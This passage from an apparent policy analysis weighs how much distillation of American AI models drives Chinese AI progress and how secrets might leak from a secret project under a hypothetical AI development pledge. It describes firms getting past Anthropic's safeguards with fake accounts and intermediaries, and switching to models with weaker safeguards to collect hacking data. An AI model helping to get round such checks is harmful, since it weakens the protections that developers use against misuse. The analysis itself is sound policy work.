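DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen models provides some of the clearest public evidence of what the method transfers. The percentage scores below come from Epoch AI. MATH is an easier mathematics test than AIME.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
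| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student reached about nine-tenths of R1's score on AIME, although R1 has about 20 times as many parameters in total. The smallest reached 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME. On the science test, it did little better than guessing among the four options, which would score 25. MATH alone therefore overstates how much of R1's ability a tiny model can absorb.

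The savings in compute vary just as widely. Compared with ordinary training, the distilled Qwen models needed several times less compute to reach a given score in science, and at least hundreds of times less in MATH. Epoch AI therefore looked for evidence in broader sets of tests. The American open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models it distilled them from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 per cent of the time. Epoch AI guesses from these examples that distillation reduces compute several-fold, though the examples measure different things.

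One can convert that guess roughly into time. If costs fall fourfold each year, as Amodei estimated, a threefold saving is worth about nine or ten months of progress:

log 3 ÷ log 4 × 12 ≈ 9.5 months

A developer that lost access to its teacher would probably lose less than this, because it would look for other data. Its savings from distillation might also have been less than threefold across all the skills it cares about. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks and weaker elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

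Distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train the base model. A developer can therefore learn something useful from a teacher model without unlimited access to it.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Some AI researchers think the effect of distillation on Chinese progress is exaggerated. They argue that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that reinforcement learning then brings the larger gains. In that stage the model has to learn from its own attempts, which use most of the computing power, and another model's answers can't replace them.

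A good start helps because a model learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong. If it has a 1 per cent chance of success on each of the 16 attempts in DeepSeek's method, at least one will be right only about 15 per cent of the time. If distilled examples raise the chance to 10 per cent, the figure is about 81 per cent:

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15

1 − 0.90¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

But a developer can get started without a teacher model. It can let its model try a problem hundreds of times and train it on the few correct answers. R1-Zero learned to reason without any examples. The harder parts are collecting varied tasks, checking answers reliably and keeping the model from exploiting flaws in the checks. A developer has to build that expertise itself. This argument is weaker for Chinese developers, because the extra attempts use compute, which they are short of.

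Lambert agrees in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows. He says it helps most when a developer enters a new field where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics. Even then, the first round of imitation is only the start of a long process of making more data and training on it. Developers of open models have also found that the strongest model is often not the best teacher and that a smaller one sometimes works better.

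If a pledge halted American development, Chinese developers could still distill from existing American models and would lose only the stronger ones that would have followed. If older models work almost as well for distillation, the halt would slow Chinese developers less than one might expect from their heavy use of American models.

Distillation doesn't necessarily keep a student model below its teacher either. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation within the company. A Chinese developer could therefore start by training on answers from American models, then use its own reinforcement learning to pass the permitted level.

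### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February it accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill in coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million more exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

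The numbers were much higher by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period in the September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
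| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total | – |
| SenseTime | not named | no total | – |

The companies reached Claude through intermediaries and accounts that hid who was using them. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers. Anthropic is accusing its competitors here, and nobody outside the company has checked its totals, but other American developers have reported similar campaigns.

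The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student model learned. Zhipu AI used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Lambert estimated in February that each exchange might contain 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that rate, Moonshot and MiniMax would together have collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to noticeably improve the later stages of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, which Lambert expected to have a negligible effect on its next model.

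CNAS writes that a third of the February total would be orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1. By Lambert's estimate, a third is only 8 to 21 times as much, and DeepSeek's actual share was smaller than the R1 dataset. By July, though, DeepSeek was making 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks as Anthropic had attributed to it in February, so Lambert's early judgement about the company is no longer conclusive.

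Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialists to prepare the data. A former Alibaba engineer said the attraction was that one expensive query could be used repeatedly. In documents from January, eight Chinese government agencies encouraged distillation as a way to bring AI into factories, but didn't tell companies to copy American models.

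Anthropic describes some help that goes beyond copying answers. It says Alibaba used Claude to develop practice tasks for reinforcement learning and to research model design, and Zhipu AI used it to write tasks, solutions and tests. This partly answers the researchers who stress reinforcement learning, since American models also help Chinese developers prepare for that stage. Lambert doubts that developers use the strongest models for much of the grading during reinforcement learning, because those models are too expensive to use that way.

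### China's response, and copying by American companies

US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, called Anthropic's accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

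Distillation isn't itself illegal, and American developers routinely use it on their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, and the complaint against Chinese companies is that they distilled deceptively and on a large scale.

American companies also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, trained the base of its model Inkling itself but began fine-tuning it with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models. They can do this openly because the Chinese companies publish the weights. Still, the leading American models draw much less on Chinese models than Chinese models draw on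 American ones. If Chinese models also contain skills that came from Claude or GPT, some of what American companies copy was originally developed in America.

### Whether distillation explains the narrow gap

The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) describes distillation as the "core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

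Some of the advisory's claims are hard to square with release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of the two models. They also write that Moonshot extracted significant data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But an American order withdrew Fable 5 in June, so it had been available for less than three weeks when Moonshot announced K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no influence on K3. Moonshot could have done a late round of fine-tuning in that time, but Fable 5 can hardly explain K3's overall strength.

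In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, published by the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) notes that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. Mahmood thinks a regular cycle of copying and releasing explains this better than independent invention does. Consistent with this, when Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

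But a steady lag has other possible explanations. Epoch AI weakly favours the view that the gap in capability has stayed much the same because the gap in compute has too. Chinese developers could also stay a constant distance behind by imitating published ideas, without distilling anyone's models.

CNAS argues that Chinese companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if they gained nothing from it. It also cites Chinese researchers who admit to relying on shortcuts, and notes that China has only a small industry for expert training data, on which American developers spend heavily. This is good evidence that distillation is useful, but it doesn't show that the gains are large. A company will copy answers if that costs less than hiring experts to write them, even when the experts would do nearly as well. China has plenty of experts, and Interconnected,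 a technology blog, expects China's data industry to grow if demand appears. The blog predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, worse for independent laboratories than for large technology companies with their own data.

Changes in the gap over time don't settle the dispute either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, another American think tank, estimates that the gap shrank from about 26 ECI points in September 2023 to 3 when R1 appeared, then grew to 9 by November 2025. A later comparison of Fable 5 and Kimi K3 puts it at 5. The gap narrowed most before the largest known distillation campaigns, widened for most of 2025 and narrowed again as the campaigns grew. SCSP says such figures can't separate the effects of distillation from China's own progress.

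Even Anthropic names talent and loopholes in the chip controls as causes besides distillation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) suggests that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could together give America a lead of 12 to 24 months. If the present lead is about six months, the loopholes and distillation together gain China 6 to 18 months. Anthropic doesn't say how much of that comes from distillation.

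Limited evidence from hacking suggests that a follower can match a withheld model without training on its answers, at least when the follower can learn from other strong models. By September Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use, but in October Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's network simulations. Moonshot could still use American models on public sale, including Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic also found in its own research that a model trained on copied exchanges can gain dangerous skills in hacking or biology even if the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. A pledge would freeze the public models too, so Moonshot's success doesn't show that China could match a secret model as easily.

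### An experiment that would measure its share

The direct way to measure the effect of distillation is to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and keep everything else the same. According to CNAS, nobody outside the Chinese companies can do this, because it would take a company's base model, its private training data and the distilled answers, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are affordable, but their results may not hold for the largest models.

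Even a perfect version of this experiment would probably overstate what China would lose. A company that couldn't copy would spend the time and money on data of its own. A better experiment would compare four versions of the same model. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| What the developer adds to the same base model | Score |
|---|---|
| Answers from the newest American model | 70 |
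| Answers from last year's American model | 67 |
| Its own data, made for the same cost | 64 |
| Nothing | 55 |

The company would lose 6 points if it lost all access to American models, and 3 if those models stopped improving. Both losses are smaller than the 15-point gap between the first and last rows, which may seem to be the value of distillation. The 3-point loss is the relevant one for a pledge under which the United States stops improving its models but keeps selling the existing ones. It would also be the easiest to measure, because American researchers could train open-weight models on answers from older and newer teachers. The loss would grow over several years as the frozen teacher fell further behind what it would otherwise have become.

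Until someone publishes such results, the most defensible reading is that distillation saves Chinese developers substantial compute and time but isn't the only reason they stay close to American developers. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, support strong action against distillation but call the size of the transfer unclear and disputed. They compare the risk of overestimating China's independent ability to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead.

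### American countermeasures

The US government began to act in April, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities. The next day, the White House science office promised in a memorandum to help American developers defend themselves. The September advisory recommended that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers.

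Export controls on chips don't cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department doesn't treat model outputs or cloud computing as items it controls. Blacklisting a Chinese developer therefore might not stop an American company from serving it. CNAS wants the president to use emergency powers to prohibit such services. Wildeford and Bearman propose sanctions and identity checks for customers who use a model heavily.

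Anthropic has also changed Claude to show a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training other models than the full reasoning. The company runs filters to detect copying attempts, asks suspicious customers to prove their identity, and has made it harder to extract the full reasoning from newer models.

These defences have had some effect. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu AI tried to collect Fable 5's answers on hacking but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to the best model of another American developer, whose safeguards it considered weaker. Part of GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability may therefore come from American models, although Zhipu attributed it to more training. One company's defences help little if a competitor sells a similar model with weaker safeguards.

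Lambert doubts that anyone can stop distillation while companies sell access to their best models. He expects limits on chips to work better, since getting access to a forbidden service is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic adds that limits on chips would also hamper distillation, because training a model on another model's answers takes compute.

### Blocking copying under a pledge

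Measures against distillation protect an American lead whether or not the United States keeps its pledge. They slow a secret Chinese attempt to pass the limit, and also slow China in catching up if the United States cheats.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead when both states agree to build nothing above the current American level. China advances at half the former American speed as long as it can learn from existing American models. If the United States blocks this completely, China advances at a third of the former American speed. The one-third figure is only an assumption.

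| | China can copy existing American models | Copying blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Time before China reaches the limit | 12 months | 18 months |
| American lead if the United States cheats at full speed and China finds out after a year | 12 months | 14 months |
| Time China then needs to match the model that the United States had when caught | 24 months | 42 months |

Blocking distillation gives American inspectors six more months to notice a Chinese breach, but it adds 18 months to China's recovery from an American one. Both recovery times are much longer than the 10 to 12 months that recent rates of progress suggest, because Chinese developers achieved those rates with a steady supply of new American models to learn from. China could shorten the recovery times by pooling its chips or discovering how the secret model worked.

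China couldn't distil the secret model in either case. Blocking takes away its ability to keep up with the permitted models and to use them for its own research.

The defences could also hinder compliance checks. A Chinese inspector who sent an American model thousands of difficult prompts would look much like a company trying to copy it. If the developer then altered the model's answers, the test would give false results. The two governments would need to agree on a separate way to test models, with unaltered answers and limits on what the inspectors could keep.

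The United States and China could also bargain over access. Interconnected suggests that tolerating some distillation may not be a bad idea. Under a pledge, the United States could let Chinese developers learn from models at or below the limit while guarding stronger ones, much as the leader in Stafford and Trager's model hands over older technology. This would reduce what the United States gained by cheating but bring China to the limit sooner, so the United States would need faster detection in return. It would also have to withhold skills such as designing viruses, which neither state should want to spread.

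## Whether people, ideas and theft carry secrets out of a closed project

Outsiders cannot distil a secret project's model, but its staff may leave or talk, spies may copy its files, and other researchers may make the same discoveries independently. Any of these could help a state that kept the pledge catch up faster. A defector or a stolen document could also reveal the cheating to that state, which may matter more.

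### Where Chinese researchers work

Most top Chinese AI researchers in the United States stay there. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 people who had earned their first degrees in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. All had co-authored papers at NeurIPS, a highly selective AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

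The Hoover Institution's study of DeepSeek, updated in June 2026, seems to suggest the opposite. Of the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers, 80 had worked or studied at an American institution, and most of those 80 are now in China. But the study started with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so we would expect most of them to be in China. Sheehan and Zhuang's figures are a better guide to how many people leave America.

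The Hoover figures are more useful for judging how much DeepSeek owed to American training. Of the 271 authors whose careers are known, 145 had worked and studied only in China. In the 2025 version of the study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart found that 63 per cent of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

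A few returnees can still make a large difference. One of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten is Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went home to found Moonshot. But Yang came from a university, where researchers publish most of what they find. People who leave companies that keep their methods private more closely resemble defectors from a secret project. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, made the former OpenAI researcher Vinces Yao its chief AI scientist in December 2025 and has since hired another, Tian Yonglong, according to Zheng (2026), in *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says*. Neither study counts such moves.

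Fewer Chinese researchers now go to America. The share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27.1 per cent in 2022 to 40.6 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent, according to a Carnegie China study described in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Peking and Tsinghua universities now top the ranking of institutions where these researchers work.

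Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports an even steeper decline, an 89 per cent fall since 2017 in AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. The full chapter in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that this figure measures arrivals minus departures, and that the balance was still positive in 2025. The data also cover only talent outside China, so they reveal little about movement between China and the United States.

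For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had made the opposite move, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China therefore has far more chances to hear about an American breach through personal contacts than the United States has to hear about a Chinese one.

### What a departing researcher can carry

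A researcher who leaves a project takes its methods and the knowledge of what failed, but leaves behind the chips, the data and the trained model. How much time this knowledge saves depends on how much of the work was trial and error.

Suppose a secret project uses 100 units of compute, 90 on experiments and 10 on the final training run. A complier that can use 5 units a month would need 20 months to repeat all of this work. If a former employee's advice lets it skip three-quarters of the experiments, it would need 32.5 units, or 6.5 months. With the same advice, a complier that can use only 1 unit a month would need 32.5 months.

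Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone. Even if a defector from an American project told China exactly what to do, China could still be years behind. Such advice is therefore worth more to the United States than to China.

The advice also covers only what the employee saw. A government can divide the work so that few people know how the parts fit together, though researchers who can't discuss their results will probably repeat each other's mistakes. The employee's knowledge of the project also stops when they leave, while the work continues.

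### How soon somebody talks

The more people know about a breach, the sooner one of them is likely to reveal it. If *n* people know and each has a yearly chance *p* of telling the other state, deliberately or by accident, then:

chance of a leak within a year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses an invented chance of 1 in 1,000 per person. Two realistic group sizes come from DeepSeek's seven papers, where 31 people appear on all seven and 356 on at least one. The last row is based on a complaint by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted by Mahmood, that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets.

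| People who know | Chance of a leak within a year | Average wait for a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 3 per cent | 32 years |
| 356 | 30 per cent | 2.8 years |
| 3,000 | 95 per cent | 4 months |

A small team could plausibly keep its secret for as long as it needed to, but a project the size of a whole company probably could not. Doubling the number of people halves the average wait for a leak, and in the earlier worked example, halving the detection delay cut the advantage gained before discovery to a quarter. But the formula assumes that people act independently and that the complier believes what it hears. One employee's story may be hard to check, and a government might hesitate to abandon a pledge on that evidence alone.

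The real chance per person is unknown and could easily be ten times higher or lower.

Researchers' silence can also reveal a secret project. Johnston and Zegart traced hundreds of DeepSeek's researchers through public records. If a core team like those 31 people suddenly stopped publishing and attending conferences, foreign analysts could notice without an insider's help. This signal is weaker than it once was because companies already keep so much secret. According to Stanford's summary, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as training dataset size for several of their most resource-intensive models.

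### Rebuilding a known advance

An academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 in about seven months, and DeepSeek matched o1 in about four. Epoch AI points out that little about these methods was public, though in both cases an announcement had shown what to aim for.

Once a complier has discovered a breach, seven months is a reasonable guess for how long it would need to match an advance that takes more skill than compute, such as a better way of using data. It would need longer to match an advance that depends on a training run it can't afford.

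A cheater could meanwhile keep learning from published research, as it could under the plan to make all AI research public. According to Stanford HAI, Chinese researchers contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, so a secret American project could learn a lot from Chinese work. Published ideas can therefore lengthen a cheater's lead as well as shorten it.

### Two groups with the same discovery

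A state can sometimes reach a rival's secret result without copying anything. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They disclosed this on December 5, 2026, in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell how closely the two findings match.

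Such coincidences are easy to explain when two groups are at a similar level. Both companies have comparably strong models and plenty of compute, and their researchers can read the same mathematical literature. Widely used cryptography is also an obvious target for anyone testing a strong model. Once models can solve a problem of this kind, several developers may solve it within a short time.

A state that has stopped at an agreed limit may never get that far. Suppose a group whose models are strong enough has a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a certain weakness, while a group with weaker models has a 1 per cent chance. Over a year:

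1 − 0.90¹² ≈ 0.72

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11

A rival at the cheater's level would probably find the weakness within the year, but a state that keeps the pledge probably wouldn't, even if it was looking. The cryptography findings therefore show that secrets are hard to monopolise when all the leaders are free to advance, and a state that keeps the pledge is not free to do so.

If the pledge allows small experiments, the complying state could still use them to find better training methods and save those methods for later, which would shorten its recovery. But experiments need compute, as Anthropic also stresses, so a state that left its research compute idle would develop few new ideas. Each state therefore has a reason to want a pledge that limits large training runs but allows research, although such research would also make a breach easier to prepare.

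The two companies told the US government before the public and are withholding their methods, but rivals now know there is something to find. A cheating state could instead secretly exploit a flaw until the other state noticed the damage or found the flaw.

### What theft can bring

In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google, including some about its computing systems. Mahmood reports that Ding took the secrets in 2022 and 2023 and meant to pass them to Chinese companies and China's national AI programme. Ding boasted of experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

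The case proves that one insider can take a great deal from a large, well-funded company, but not that any Chinese developer caught up as a result. A developer would still need ten thousand chips to use instructions for connecting that many.

Mahmood also describes an older campaign against American and French aviation companies, which shows that a state can pursue secrets for years. Between about 2013 and 2018, the Chinese intelligence officer Yanjun Xu recruited people inside the companies and coordinated attempts to hack them. A jury convicted him in 2021. OpenAI has reported attempts by a Chinese group to break in through deceptive messages since at least 2024.

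Trained weights would be a much bigger prize than documents, because a thief with enough chips could use the model at once. In the example from the start, detection took ten months, recovery six and building the model six, so the lead lasted ten months. If the November defector had also brought methods that cut recovery to three months, the lead would have lasted seven months. If the complier had obtained the weights that day and could run them immediately:

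10 + 0 − 6 = 4 months

Stealing the weights would therefore remove the whole recovery time, but not the months before anyone knew. The cheater would still have its newer, unfinished work, and probably more computing power for running copies of the model.

Nobody has publicly documented a state stealing a frontier model's weights, but many insiders believe it happens. The consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed employees of American developers for a 2025 report, which Mahmood cites. Some joked that their company was the leading Chinese AI laboratory because China was probably spying on everything it did. Aschenbrenner complained that there were almost no background checks or internal barriers. These accounts are second-hand, and some are a few years old, but they agree with RAND's assessment, mentioned earlier, that companies would probably need help to withstand a state.

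Leaks from companies are weaker evidence about a secret government project. A company is harder to protect because it has to serve customers and hire quickly. A government can cut its machines off from outside networks and admit only people it has investigated. Even then, spies may get in. The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb, lost important designs to Soviet spies. The Soviet Union still didn't test a bomb until 1949, four years after the United States, partly because it had to obtain uranium and build reactors. The need for chips would similarly slow a state that stole AI secrets.

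A spy who steals secrets from the project also reveals the breach to the complying state. Announcing the breach could expose that state's source, so it might instead demand an inspection of the suspected site without explaining why, or secretly resume training. Secret training would shorten the cheater's lead, but the complying state would then be hiding its own breach. If the cheater exposed that breach first, other countries might blame the complying state instead.

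A state that secretly breaks an AI pledge can also steal secrets from others. Mahmood expects that closer ties between China's developers and its government would let researchers tell the intelligence services which American secrets they need.

### Chinese secrecy rules

China has been making it harder for AI researchers to leave the country. In May 2026, government agencies began requiring leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Companies also asked some top researchers to hand in their passports, as those at DeepSeek had already been required to do (The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*).

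New exit rules followed on September 15, allowing China to stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules and endanger its "industrial or technological security". In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns that officials can define such terms vaguely and adjust them easily.

Later that month, officials told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus had increased Beijing's fear of losing technology, and Beijing forced Meta to undo the deal. The restrictions aren't a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether they cover every restricted researcher's family, as 黃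 points out in *怕都跑去美國？* (2026).

Leaving a relative at home makes defecting much harder, so these rules probably lower the chance that someone on a secret Chinese project would reveal it. If they cut each person's yearly chance of revealing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the average wait for a leak from 356 people would double, from 2.8 years to 5.6. Because the rules also cover people doing ordinary commercial work, American analysts can't take a cancelled trip as a sign that a researcher has joined a secret project.

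Semafor notes that the rules could make it harder for Chinese companies to keep prized engineers. Higher pay already draws people to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Bloomberg reports that ambitious researchers may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. But someone who leaves before joining a secret project takes none of its secrets, so China might lose talent and still protect its project.

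### American secrecy rules

The United States relies more on deciding whom to let in. The Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times. Mahmood supports stronger vetting, citing a Chinese law that obliges citizens to help the intelligence services and an estimate that about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American companies earned their undergraduate degrees in China.

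However, a degree from a Chinese university is poor evidence that someone is a spy. Sheehan and Zhuang recall that many high-profile US indictments of Chinese researchers collapsed. Broad suspicion could also drive Chinese researchers home with what they know. In a Quincy Institute brief, Simon (2026) argues that closing off educational exchange may weaken American talent more than it harms China.

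This problem would be acute for a secret American project. In the 2019 NeurIPS sample, only 31 per cent of the researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States, while 27 per cent had taken theirs in China. Some of the others have since become citizens, but a government that admitted only people who could easily pass a security check would exclude much of the country's best talent. The project would leak less, but it would probably advance more slowly, which would also reduce what the United States gained by cheating.

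Protection against theft is still uneven. In the 2026 defence budget law, Congress ordered the Department of War to develop security standards for AI, including standards for protecting buildings and networks. Mahmood objects that the law sets no date for implementing them and applies only to direct military contractors. Stricter standards would guard permitted models against a Chinese cheater but also make it harder for Chinese spies to discover an American breach.

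An American who wanted to expose a breach would find it easier to leave the country than a Chinese counterpart would. Speaking out still wouldn't be easy, because AI companies have reportedly used very restrictive non-disclosure agreements, and an employee of a secret government project could go to prison for revealing it. A pledge could require both states to protect people who report violations to an agreed inspectorate, and to let key researchers travel and meet foreign colleagues regularly. If one state then withdrew a whole team from those meetings, the other would have a reason to ask for an inspection.
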